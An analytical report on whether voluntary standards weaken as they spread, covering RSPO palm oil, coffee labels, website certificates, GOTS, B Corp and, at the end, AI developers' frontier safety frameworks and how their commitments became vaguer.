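Certified palm oil's share of the world market doesn't suggest a simple trade-off between strictness and growth. *Designing for value* (Winters, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) puts the share at 15%, using an RSPO figure from 2012. By the 2024 revision it was around 20%, according to Dialogue Earth's *New palm oil standards raise deforestation concerns*. The label reached that share despite its ban on deforestation, though it might have grown faster without the ban.

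The 2024 revision is harder to classify. It still protects "high carbon stock" forests but defines them differently. The 2018 standard used the High Carbon Stock Approach's toolkit to identify them, based on features such as canopy height and species mix. Under the new definition, a forest qualifies if clearing it would lose more carbon than the new plantation would absorb over one planting cycle, about 25 years.

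Suppose a plantation would absorb 40 tonnes of carbon per hectare. The new definition would protect a forest that would lose 60 tonnes, but not a young forest that would lose 35, even if its trees and wildlife would have qualified it under the toolkit. In the terms used for forestry, the standard would still cover the same issue and contain a firm rule, but the performance level would have dropped.

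The Rainforest Action Network and Greenpeace argue that the change lets growers clear natural forest. Greenpeace also considers the penalty for clearing land after November 2018 too weak, because a company may have to restore only about a seventh of the area and could still profit from the plantation. The RSPO's standards director told Dialogue Earth that "substantively, nothing's really changed", and the RSPO notes that the definition refers to an auditors' manual that includes the old toolkit. WWF, which helped to found the RSPO and sits on the group that steered the review, also says the forests remain protected.

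Each side may be right about the part it describes. The definition by itself is looser for some forests, but an auditor who follows the manual could still apply the old test. Greenpeace expects companies and auditors to exploit the contradiction between the two. Comparing the land that auditors approve for planting under each edition would help settle the dispute.

The RSPO says it made the change because the 2018 rules were hard to put into practice. It had promised a version of the forest method for countries such as Liberia and Gabon, which have extensive forest and a young palm oil industry, but six years later that version did not exist. Making a standard workable for new growers is one way to expand it, so this explanation is compatible with the fourth premise. But the same revision added duties to report water use and to look for human rights problems among direct suppliers, so the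 standard as a whole did not simply become easier to meet.

Stricter rules also have to change what growers do. Jespersen and colleagues cite studies published between 2016 and 2020 that found RSPO certification had a negligible or modest effect on orangutan numbers, fires and forest loss.

### Coffee labels in the mass market

Coffee provides the best support for the fourth premise. The political scientist Janina Grabs studied coffee labels for more than three years. In Evidensia's *How effective is private regulation in incentivizing more sustainable production practices*, she estimates that 40% to 50% of the world's coffee meets at least one label's standard.

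In 2001, campaign groups and large buyers agreed on principles for sustainable coffee that emphasised growing it under shade trees, which shelter wildlife but usually reduce the harvest. Buyers were supposed to pay more to make up for the smaller harvest. Later definitions put more weight on higher yields and on avoiding the worst uses of chemicals. Grabs's chapter *Changing Farming Practices* (2020) finds that many labels lowered their requirements for the practices that cost farmers most over the long run, such as keeping permanent shade. Others let farmers meet these requirements in stages.

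The labels' owners wanted farmers with less money and education to be able to join, which is a reason to phase in difficult rules. They also wanted to attract big roasters. As Grabs explains in Daily Coffee News' *A Chat with Janina Grabs on the New Book ‘Selling Sustainability Short’* (2020), the owners didn't require roasters to certify more than a small share of their coffee, and let them switch freely between countries to find the cheapest certified beans. The owners also promised larger harvests, which appealed to roasters worried about future supplies.

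This mostly fits the premise, since the owners changed their terms to scale up. But some of the changes relaxed requirements for roasters and not for farmers. When a roaster buys fewer certified beans, a farmer's certificate is no weaker as evidence about the farm, though the change affects farms later through prices.

After 2008, more farmers sought certification while roasters cut back their commitments to buy. In Honduras, the premium for certified coffee roughly halved over ten years. Farmers could also sell only 30% to 50% of certified coffee as certified. At a hypothetical premium of 10 cents a pound, a farmer who sells 40% of the crop as certified earns an average of 4 cents more per pound. If the premium halves, the average falls to 2 cents, but keeping shade trees costs as much as before. The farmer then has more reason to leave the label, or to stay and neglect the rules.

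In *The Impact of VSS on Sustainable Coffee Production in Latin America* (2020), Dietz, Grabs and colleagues studied about 1,900 certified and uncertified farmers in Honduras, Colombia and Costa Rica. They matched farmers on characteristics such as age, education and farm size, then compared them on 38 indicators, from income to erosion. Certified farmers did no better or worse on 63% of the indicators, better on around a quarter and worse on 10%.

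The results differed widely between labels, and strict wording was not enough to produce a good one:

| Label | Requirements on paper | Extra price and training per farmer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairtrade with organic | High | High | Better on 61% of indicators |
| Rainforest Alliance | High | High | Better on 55% |
| UTZ | High | Low | No difference on 76% |
| Nespresso AAA | Low | High | No difference on 79% |
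| 4C | Low | Low | No difference on 80% |

Two labels in the table, 4C and UTZ, had little effect for different reasons. 4C required little, so farmers could comply without changing much. UTZ scored well in the team's index of written requirements, but its farmers mostly did not carry them out, which a researcher who coded only the texts would have missed. The average UTZ group in Honduras had 800 producers, which left little money for training each one.

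Dietz and colleagues explain it with what they call the mainstreaming paradox. A label usually starts with farmers who already come close to its standard. As it grows, it takes in farmers who need more training and equipment, so it costs more to bring each one up to standard. Meanwhile, companies and charities tend to spend less per farmer than they did in the pilot projects. Farmers then join without being able to comply. This combines two of the premises, because the applicants get weaker and the label keeps its demand only on paper.

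However, the same team noticed that labels often attracted stronger producers, with larger farms or more education. That is evidence against the idea that growth brings in members weaker than the farmers who stay outside. The 63% reflects only what the team measured, which was what certification changed. As with ISO 9001, a buyer can still learn something from a label that changes nothing if the farms that join were better to begin with.

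In *Additionality and Implementation Gaps in Voluntary Sustainability Standards*, Dietz and Grabs (2022) looked more closely at the 659 Honduran farmers in the project and concluded that no label had grown substantially while continuing to make a strong difference to farms. The commercially successful labels had little impact, and the stricter ones were hard to join and did not cover all of the farmers' costs.

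Castka and Corbett's comparison of 41 labels seems to contradict this, because it found no clear link between strictness and spread. But they measured how strict the labels were, while Dietz and Grabs measured effects on farms, and the two can differ widely, as UTZ shows. Neither study followed the same labels over time, so the coffee study can't show that the large labels had a greater effect when they were small. The history of the shade requirements is better evidence of a decline, though only in the written requirements.

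Strict wording seems to help when farmers can afford to follow it. *Mainstreamed voluntary sustainability standards* found less compliance that existed only on paper where rules were strict and farmers knew about them, and where farmers got a higher price for their coffee. Some farmers left Rainforest Alliance and 4C after finding that they could earn about as much without the rules, for example by selling high-quality beans. A standard's owner that keeps its demands high without securing a better price for farmers may lose members, as the premise assumes.

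### Who asks for changes to a draft

Most owners of sustainability standards publish a draft and invite comments before they revise the text. In *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards*, van der Ven (2022) used these comments to observe the pressure on owners more directly. The study covers 7,945 comments on eight drafts from six owners, for products ranging from farmed trout to jewellery. Two assistants classified the request in each comment and checked whether the next version changed accordingly.

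Most comments asked for no change in strictness. About 40% simply agreed with the draft and 23% asked for clearer wording. But people who wanted a weaker text outnumbered those who wanted a stronger one, and they got their way more often:

| What the comment asked for | Comments | Followed by a matching change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker text | 845 | 240 | 28.4% |
| A clearer text | 1,799 | 256 | 14.2% |
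| A stronger text | 519 | 42 | 8.1% |

The owners accepted 7.8% of requests to strengthen the text, about the same as the rate for comments overall. They were unusually willing to accept requests to weaken it.

Industry wrote two thirds of the signed comments, but its comments were less likely than others to lead to a change, except when they asked for a weaker text. Small and medium-sized firms were somewhat more successful than other commenters. About half of their successful comments asked for a weaker text, and only 2% asked for a stronger one. These are often the firms a standard needs to reach to grow, so this result fits the fourth premise quite closely.

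Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules too, and not always to protect people or the environment. One company commenting on a jewellery standard wanted it to ban gold and gems from unregistered small-scale miners. Van der Ven suggests the company may have been trying to raise costs for smaller competitors.

One consultation, for the Sustainable Agriculture Network, supplied 6,844 of the comments, or 86%. The network wrote the standard behind the Rainforest Alliance seal. The overall percentages largely depend on that consultation, but the pattern doesn't, because requests for a weaker text were the most successful kind for five of the six standard owners. The coding also treats a request for less paperwork the same way as a request to allow more pesticide, though dropping paperwork might not make a certificate less informative.

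A bigger problem with using the study to show that standards decline is that comments change a draft, which may be much stricter than the edition in force. Suppose the current rule requires 10% shade, the draft proposes 40% and the final text requires 25%. The study would count a successful request to weaken the text, but farmers would still face a stricter rule than before. An owner that expects objections may even propose a stricter rule than it wants. The study is good evidence of which way commenters push, but a researcher would have to compare the final text with the previous edition to find out whether the standard got weaker.

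### When a lower bar achieves more

An owner can admit that a standard is softer and still defend it, because a softer standard can attract more producers. Winters and colleagues treat a programme's effect on sustainability as the product of two main components, how rigorous it is and how many producers take part, so a strict standard that nobody joins has no effect.

The Sustainable Agriculture Network launched a cattle programme in 2010, with 135 criteria. By April 2014 it had certified three farms and one slaughterhouse. The three farms belonged to the same company and were all in Brazil, which has the world's largest commercial beef herd.

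In an invented example, a region has 10,000 coffee farms of one hectare each, and a typical farm has 10 shade trees. A strict label requires 40 trees per farm and attracts 500 farms, while a lenient one requires 15 and attracts 5,000.

| Label | Farms that join | Farms that have to plant | Trees each one plants | Total planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Lenient, typical farms join | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 |
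| Lenient, most joiners already comply | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |

In the second row, the lenient label adds 10,000 more trees than the strict one, so someone who cares only about the region's wildlife should prefer it. A buyer who wants coffee from well-shaded farms should prefer the strict label, because it guarantees 40 trees. The lenient one guarantees only 15, and the buyer can't tell which of the 5,000 farms have more. A more lenient standard can therefore do more good even though each certificate is weaker evidence of shade.

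The third row shows how the defence can fail. If 4,000 of the 5,000 farms already had 15 trees, the lenient label adds only a third as many trees as the strict one. The field results for 4C, which show no difference on 80% of indicators, look more like this row than the one above it. Multiplying membership by the strictness of a standard's wording is also misleading, because UTZ had strict wording and many members but almost no effect on each farm.

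Winters and colleagues would rather attract producers by giving them more than by asking less of them. A programme could offer better access to loans or to training that raises yields before a producer meets the whole standard. Evidence from coffee suggests that this is expensive, because the labels that made the most difference also paid and trained farmers the most. Grabs's chapter in *Selling Sustainability Short?* (2020) similarly links changes on farms to clear, strict rules and substantial extra payments, and notes that most labels are moving away from strict rules. *Assessing the institutionalization of private sustainability governance in a changing coffee sector* (Grabs, 2020) finds that the industry still questions whether it should routinely pay more for certified coffee.

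Winters and colleagues also recommend setting clear expectations for each stage on the way to full compliance, so that outsiders can follow a producer's progress. If the certificate named the stage, a label could admit the farm with 15 trees and still distinguish it from the farm with 40, but only buyers who read more than the logo would see the difference.

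## Standards that became stricter as they spread

Growth doesn't always lead to softer rules. The owners of coffee labels relaxed theirs to bring in big roasters, but website certificates, the Global Organic Textile Standard and the B Corp label for companies all have stricter rules now than when they had few users. For the textile standard and B Corp, however, the law was changing at about the same time, so growth may not be what made their rules stricter.

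### How a browser checks a certificate

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to make sure that it has reached the bank's domain (its web address) and not an impostor. The website presents a certificate, a small signed file that links the domain to the key the site uses for encryption. The process has four steps:

1. The website's operator asks a certificate issuer for a certificate.
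2. The issuer tests whether the operator controls the domain, for example by asking it to put a random code at a particular address on the site.
3. If the code appears there, the issuer signs the certificate and enters it in a public log.
4. On every visit, the browser checks the signature, the domain and the expiry date, and many browsers also check for proof of logging. If a check fails, the browser warns the user or blocks the page.

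The operator chooses the issuer and pays any fee, as the brake maker chooses and pays its certifier. But the browser checks the certificate for the user every time, with almost no effort, and accepts only certificates from issuers on a trusted list.

Browser makers have removed issuers from that list. In 2011 they removed DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, after a hacker used its systems to create false certificates for Google and other sites. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. In 2018 Google and Mozilla finished phasing out certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, because it had repeatedly broken the rules. Google stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust in 2024 for similar reasons.

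Public logs make such failures easier to find. Google's Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since April 2018. Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate services, says logging lets people detect wrongly issued certificates and have them revoked. For example, a bank can search the logs for its domain and find a certificate it never requested. The logs don't show whether the issuer did its check properly, so someone still has to look for wrongly issued certificates.

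### Shorter lives for certificates

Encrypted pages went from less than half of those people loaded in Chrome in 2015 to more than 90% by 2020. The rules became stricter before, during and after that growth:

| In force from | Longest life of a new certificate |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 60 months |
| 2015 | 39 months |
| 2018 | 825 days |
| 2020 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days |
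| March 2029 | 47 days |

Issuers and browser makers agree on most of these rules in a voluntary group, the CA/Browser Forum. *Ballot 193* (2017), which set the 825-day limit, needed votes from two thirds of the issuers and more than half of the browser makers. This threshold appears to let issuers block any change that would lose them customers, and in 2019 they voted down a limit of about 13 months. Apple then announced that its Safari browser would reject any certificate issued from September 2020 that was valid for more than 398 days. Issuers had to comply, because few website owners would buy a certificate that didn't work on an iPhone.

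The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted for the next cut in certificate lifetimes, to 47 days, while five abstained and none voted against. Apple, which had proposed the cut, voted in favour, as did Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. By then, issuers had learned that browser makers could act without them, and software that renews certificates automatically had become common.

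The ballot attributes the change partly to growth. A certificate is accurate on the day of issue, but the domain may later change hands or someone may steal the key. Issuers are supposed to revoke such certificates, in some cases within 24 hours, but they do not always do so. Browsers also have to check with another computer whether a certificate is still valid, and according to the ballot, these services do not protect users adequately at the internet's current scale. The browser makers responded by making certificates expire sooner.

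If a domain changes hands at a random point in a certificate's validity period, the previous owner's certificate remains valid for half that period on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and about 24 days for a 47-day one.

Issuers may also reuse an old domain check when they issue a new certificate. Under the earlier limits, the check could be 398 days old and the certificate could last another 398 days, so the evidence could be 796 days old when the certificate expired. From 2029 the maximum will be 57 days, because a check can be at most 10 days old at issue and a certificate can last at most 47 days.

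TWCA, a certificate issuer that abstained, agreed that shorter certificate lifetimes reduce risk but objected to going below 100 days. Helme reports in *Shorter certificates are coming* that TWCA argued nobody could show users how much risk would remain at that length. TWCA also warned that sites unable to automate their renewals might give up encryption. The full effect won't be visible until after 2029, but widespread adoption puts a site that gives up encryption at a disadvantage, since browsers now mark unencrypted pages as insecure.

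### A narrower claim with better proof

A criminal who registers a domain that resembles a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, because the usual certificate now proves only that its holder controls the domain. It does not prove who owns the site or whether the owner is honest.

Issuers used to sell many website certificates that named the company behind a site, after checking its business records. They still sell some, including "extended validation" certificates, which require the strictest identity check. But in December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, began offering the public free certificates that prove only control of a domain. Software can check that in seconds, while confirming a company's identity usually requires a person. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing the company's name in the address bar, so sites had less reason to pay for the identity check.

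The 2025 ballot tightened the rules on identity checks far less than those on domain checks. Issuers will still be able to reuse a check of a company's details for 398 days. When a 47-day certificate expires, the identity evidence behind it could therefore be up to 445 days old, compared with 57 days for the domain evidence.

Whether wider adoption weakened the evidence therefore depends on what the certificate is meant to show. It is better evidence than it was in 2012 that a connection is really to the domain in the address bar, but it is almost no evidence that the business is honest. If, to use invented figures, 99% of honest sites and 97% of fraudulent ones had a certificate, seeing one would multiply the odds that a site is honest by only 99/97, or about 1.02. Google replaced Chrome's padlock in 2023, partly because users thought it meant that a site was trustworthy.

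The narrower claim also helped make the strict checking possible. A proper check of a domain costs almost nothing, so an issuer saves little by skipping it. This is why a price of zero did not ruin the checks, although the premise about competing certifiers implies that it should have. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, could save most of their costs by inventing a reading. If issuers needed a person to check identity every 47 days, they too would save more by skipping the check.

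### Organic textiles and due diligence laws

The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) applies to organic fabrics and clothes and to the factories that make them. Four organisations from Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan launched it in 2006. In *How Due Diligence Transforms Private Sustainability Governance*, Marx and Otteburn (2026) report that more than 14,600 facilities in 89 countries are now certified to it. They compared the published versions of the standard and a draft of the next one to see how its social rules changed once governments began passing due diligence laws, which require companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their supply chains and to act on what they find.

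| Version | Main change to the social rules |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (2011) | Factories must put someone in charge of social matters and set up a basic complaints process |
| 5.0 (2017) | Bans bribery and other corruption |
| 6.0 (2020) | First mentions human rights, in a single requirement |
| 7.0 (2023) | Adds a full due diligence process, with more precise rules on wages, hours, forced labour and union rights |
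| 8.0 (draft, 2025) | Clarifies risk assessments and adds a plan for managing greenhouse gas emissions |

The United Nations adopted its principles on business and human rights in 2011, but the Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) did not include a sentence on the subject until nine years later. GOTS was already spreading during those years, so neither growth nor voluntary international guidance was enough to bring about a large change. That change came in 2023, when some European countries had passed due diligence laws and the European Union was preparing its own.

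GOTS then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to compare version 7.0 with the OECD's due diligence guidance and publish the result. The OECD found that the standard fully met four of nine general criteria and 69% of the detailed ones. Marx and Otteburn scored the draft of version 8.0 themselves and found that it would meet eight of the general criteria and 86% of the detailed ones, which is still short of full alignment because that requires all nine.

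Marx and Otteburn coded more than 500 comments on the drafts of versions 7.0 and 8.0, most of them from businesses, and found no business that asked for a weaker due diligence rule. In van der Ven's study of other standards, requests to weaken a draft had been the most successful kind. Businesses probably didn't ask for a weaker rule because the law would soon require some of them to do due diligence anyway, and a standard that matched the law could help them do it. A company already under a legal duty also gains if its competitors face the same rule.

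GOTS also changed its procedures. It published handbooks for factories and certifiers, required factories to supply more data, and in 2025 started training auditors to assess due diligence. It is helping to develop a satellite system for monitoring cotton fields.

The owner gave up some independence in return for this new role. It used to write social rules for a field with few laws, but now adapts them to public rules and the OECD's benchmark. In 2024 the four founding organisations transferred ownership to a foundation run by experts, because their differing interests had delayed decisions. The foundation is also extending its work to synthetic fibres through a second standard, which a GOTS representative called "painful" because the founders had built their reputation on organic fibres.

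Marx and Otteburn name two other possible causes: competition from other textile standards, and an organic cotton fraud in India that GOTS investigated in 2020. They argue that neither explains why GOTS hired someone to follow legislation full time. They interviewed GOTS's own representatives, and they studied what the rules require, not whether factories treat workers better. Version 7.0 requires more process evidence than earlier versions did, but farmers or factories may not carry out strict rules, as with UTZ coffee.

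The European Union has since weakened the law, scaling back its due diligence directive in February 2026. Marx and Otteburn still expect GOTS to keep its new rules and to apply them to the many certified companies that are too small for the law to cover. If companies start asking for weaker due diligence rules in later revisions of GOTS, once the legal pressure eases, that would confirm that the law had kept them from objecting.

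### B Corp and the points system

A B Corp is a company allowed to use the logo of B Lab, an American non-profit, because it has met B Lab's social and environmental standards. B Lab U.S. & Canada counts 82 companies in the first group, certified in 2007. By June 2026 there were more than 10,800 B Corps in 102 countries (Pioneers Post, *Ricola and Rituals among first B Corps certified under new standards*, 2026). The number in Britain grew from 62 to more than 3,000 in just over a decade (Sillitoe, *New chapter for B Corp*, 2026).

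For most of that time, a company needed 80 points out of 200 across five areas, with no minimum in any of them. It could pass with 70 points for its treatment of staff and customers and 10 for everything else. B Lab U.S. & Canada's *20 Years of the B Corp Movement, Part Two* (2026) acknowledges that companies largely assessed themselves, and B Lab then reviewed what they submitted.

The required score still excluded many companies. The median among those that completed the assessment was 50.9, according to Dr. Bronner's (2025), the American soap company that became the system's best-known critic. Dr. Bronner's objected to which companies were certified. Nespresso and Unilever Australia became B Corps in 2022, and Nestlé Health Science followed in 2023. Two years before Nespresso's certification, some of its coffee suppliers in Guatemala were accused of employing young children, according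 to the BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*. Nespresso said at the time that it had zero tolerance of child labour and would act immediately.

Dr. Bronner's signed an open letter of protest in June 2022 and warned B Lab privately in January 2023 that it would probably leave. When the company announced its departure in February 2025, its score of 206.7 was the highest of any B Corp. Scrumbles, a British pet-food company, also chose not to renew. Its co-founder complained that certification had started to feel like little more than a marketing badge, Just Food reported.

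These departures suggest that adoption can also weaken a certificate by driving out sound companies that dislike sharing a logo with unsound ones. Suppose 100 companies hold a certificate and 80 are sound. If 20 unsound companies join, the share of sound ones falls from 80% to 67%. If 20 sound companies then leave in protest, it falls to 60%, even though the audit has not changed. Two departures among about 10,000 members are not evidence that this happened to B Corp on any scale.

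### The new B Corp standard

B Lab published its new standard in April 2025, two months after Dr. Bronner's announced its departure. Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification of businesses* (2025) reports that the consultation had begun in December 2020, so the departure can't have prompted the new standard. The earlier complaints may still have influenced the drafts.

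A company now has to meet minimum requirements in each of seven areas, including climate, human rights and fair work. Larger companies face more requirements. B Lab also excludes companies that earn 1% or more of their revenue from activities such as tobacco, weapons or fossil fuel production. Companies must look for human rights problems in their supply chains and act on them. Dr. Bronner's had asked for a tougher rule requiring large companies to certify all their major supply chains to credible outside standards.

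Outside auditors now check companies and decide whether to certify them, under the same ISO rules as certifiers of management systems. B Lab has approved only two, TO-CERT and SCS Global Services, so companies have little opportunity to shop around for a lenient one. Audits typically take one to ten days, according to B Lab's *Guidance for all B Corps due to recertify in 2026 and 2027*. A company can pass with minor failings but gets six months to correct major ones. The certificate lasts five years, with further audits during that time.

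The new system no longer provides the company scores that B Lab used to publish, which let shoppers distinguish a company with 206.7 points from one with 80. B Lab considered a category for companies that exceeded the requirements but left it out. The logo should now be stronger evidence that a company has no glaring weakness, but shoppers have less information to help them identify the best companies.

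Growth was one reason for the stricter rules. B Lab U.S. & Canada explains that the logo depends on trust, which is easy to lose, and Sillitoe also reports that growth prompted the change. Another reason was an EU directive on green claims, which restricts the sustainability labels companies may show to consumers. Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes* advised companies that wanted to use the logo in the EU to certify under the new rules before 27 September 2026. The consultation began before the EU adopted the directive, so the law did not start the reform, but it set a deadline and gave B Lab another reason to use outside auditors.

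There is still little evidence of the new standard's effect. The first nine companies passed in June 2026, and all nine had been B Corps for years. By September, 20 British companies had passed, and L'OCCITANE Group, a multinational cosmetics company, announced that parts of its business had too. These results show that some existing members can meet the new rules, but companies confident of passing probably went first, and existing members have to meet only some of the requirements at first.

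B Lab U.S. & Canada also reports that trust in the certification rose from 44% to 50% in a year. The new audits are unlikely to explain the rise, since the first companies had only just passed them. The rise may even be evidence against the idea that the complaints had damaged the label. A better measure would be how many existing B Corps fail, leave or have to make large changes by the time all are due for recertification. Until then, companies certified under the old and new rules will carry the same logo.

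### Conditions that might explain the difference

Four conditions could explain why these standards became stricter:

| Condition | Website certificates | GOTS | B Corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relying party can refuse a bad certificate cheaply | Yes, through the browser | Partly, since brands can switch suppliers | Shoppers can, but cannot easily spot one |
| Outsiders can repeat the check | Yes, for control of a domain | Only a little | Only a little |
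| The law provides a backstop | It played little part | Yes, though now weaker | Yes, in the EU |
| Penalties fall on the certifier | Yes, removal from browsers | Marx and Otteburn did not study this | B Lab oversees the auditors, but the system is new |

The three standards are a biased sample because all of them became stricter as they spread. A condition found among them can't be enough by itself to make a standard stricter if it was also present where standards became laxer or were always lax.

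Being able to refuse a certificate helps keep a standard strict only if the party relying on it is harmed when the certificate is wrong. Coffee roasters could easily turn down certified beans, but they used that power to get easier terms, and many labels became laxer. Browser makers have more reason to be strict, because users blame the browser or switch to another if it leads them to an impostor site. Even so, browser makers can't always refuse certificates immediately. They phased out Symantec's over more than a year because rejecting them overnight would have broken a large number of websites.

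**Repeatable checks.** Anyone with the right equipment could repeat the pollution readings in Gujarat, but auditors still reported false ones until Duflo and colleagues paid for repeat measurements. The auditors were lax, but this doesn't show that they had become laxer. The palm oil standard may have weakened. Outsiders can use satellites to see where growers have cleared forest, but in 2024 the RSPO still adopted a definition that is looser for some forests. Outsiders can expose growers who break a rule by repeating a measurement, but members can still vote to weaken the rule.

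Due diligence laws give companies a reason to want accurate certificates. Marx and Otteburn note that these laws have not so far treated a certificate as a "safe harbour", meaning automatic protection from liability. A clothing brand therefore remains responsible for what happens in its supply chain even if every factory is certified. European law also backed the biofuel schemes, but there a certificate was enough to satisfy the law. Many of those schemes were lax, although Lambin and Thorlakson's account doesn't establish that they had once been stricter.

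American accountants can lose their licences for signing false opinions, but that threat did not prevent the copied SOC 2 reports that accountants described in 2026. To deter cheating, a penalty has to be likely as well as severe. Suppose a certifier saves $1,000 on each of 1,000 clients by skipping checks and would lose a business worth $20 million if anyone found out. Cheating is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 5%. Public logs raise that chance for issuers of website certificates, because any domain owner or researcher can search the logs for false certificates. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so cheating on them is harder to discover.

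## Frontier safety frameworks: companies that write their own standard

ISO, the RSPO and B Lab write rules for other organisations to follow. An AI developer that publishes a frontier safety framework writes rules for itself, decides whether it has kept to them and can change them without outside approval. No certifiers compete for its business and it has no members to attract, so if frameworks have become weaker as more developers published them, neither motive for leniency can explain it.

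### What a framework commits a developer to

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone with an ordinary science degree to make a biological weapon. A typical framework deals with this in four steps:

1. The developer names a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make the model dangerous without extra protection. Here it is the ability to give such a person significant help with a weapon.
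2. It tests the model for that ability, usually before release and sometimes during training.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. These might be filters that block dangerous requests, or tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer holds back the release or pauses development until they are.

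METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
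| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Testing meant to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 |

So even before the recent revisions, a third of the frameworks had no condition for stopping development.

### Evidence that a model is below a threshold

Unlike a management-system certificate, a framework commits the developer to providing evidence of outcomes by testing what the model can do. But the thresholds describe real-world effects, such as a novice making a weapon, and developers cannot safely test for those directly. They use substitutes, including exam-style biology questions and trials that measure how much a model helps novices.

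An easy test is useful only while models fail it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model would pass a biology quiz 99% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. A fail then multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by 90. If models improve until harmless ones pass 95% of the time, nearly every model passes, and a pass multiplies the odds of danger by only 99/95, or about 1.04, so the developer learns almost nothing from running the same quiz.

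Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described much the same problem when it rewrote its framework (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but a pass isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

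A developer can also get a reassuring result by not testing hard enough. After its first year with a framework, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. In October 2024 it replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company but also let it choose the tests.

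The evidence for some thresholds is mostly judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached what was then a threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives the same number for March 2026.

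Twelve of twenty signatories is 60%, but the share depends on which developers count as eligible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not published, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published. Adoption is also becoming less voluntary, because laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some developers to have a framework.

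### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the matter, to 100%. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored each part first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

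Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and the Canadian developer Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the highest-scoring practices from any company on each criterion would score 51%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
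| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The scores are low partly because the companies are measured against airlines and nuclear operators, which have had decades to develop their methods. The 51% is more informative because it counts only commitments that at least one AI company has already made. The gap is widest in governance, where a developer could copy ordinary corporate practice. For example, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. (SaferAI helped G42 write that framework, which came third with 24%.) In risk analysis, by contrast, no company had much worth copying. None had stated the probability at which a severe harm would become unacceptable.

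On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the team considered at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Perhaps the leaders could learn from the others. Or perhaps a company whose models are nowhere near a threshold can promise a great deal because it doesn't expect to have to keep its promises soon.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would score lower than one that ignores its detailed framework. They note that Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised. The scores also reflect whether a company has a threshold, but not whether that threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. The team scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, so the 34% does not reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

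### Commitments that became vaguer at xAI and Google DeepMind

Two of the companies revised their frameworks while the team was at work, so it could compare the versions line by line.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | xAI may show vetted outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency | It may notify law enforcement |
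| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | The same threshold without the number |
| Google DeepMind | Two thresholds for cyberattacks, with numerical benchmarks | One more general threshold |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its case that a model is safe as tests and threats change | It may do so if it considers this necessary |
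| Google DeepMind | It names three internal councils that oversee the framework | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors | It may justify a release by how little risk the model adds to that from competitors' models |

Most of these changes leave the frameworks covering the same subjects but remove the part that an outsider could check. If a framework's threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, critics can collect figures and argue that the company has crossed it. That argument is much harder to make when the threshold is "substantially accelerating" research. In the terms that Judge-Lord and colleagues used for forestry, the frameworks have kept their scope but become less prescriptive.

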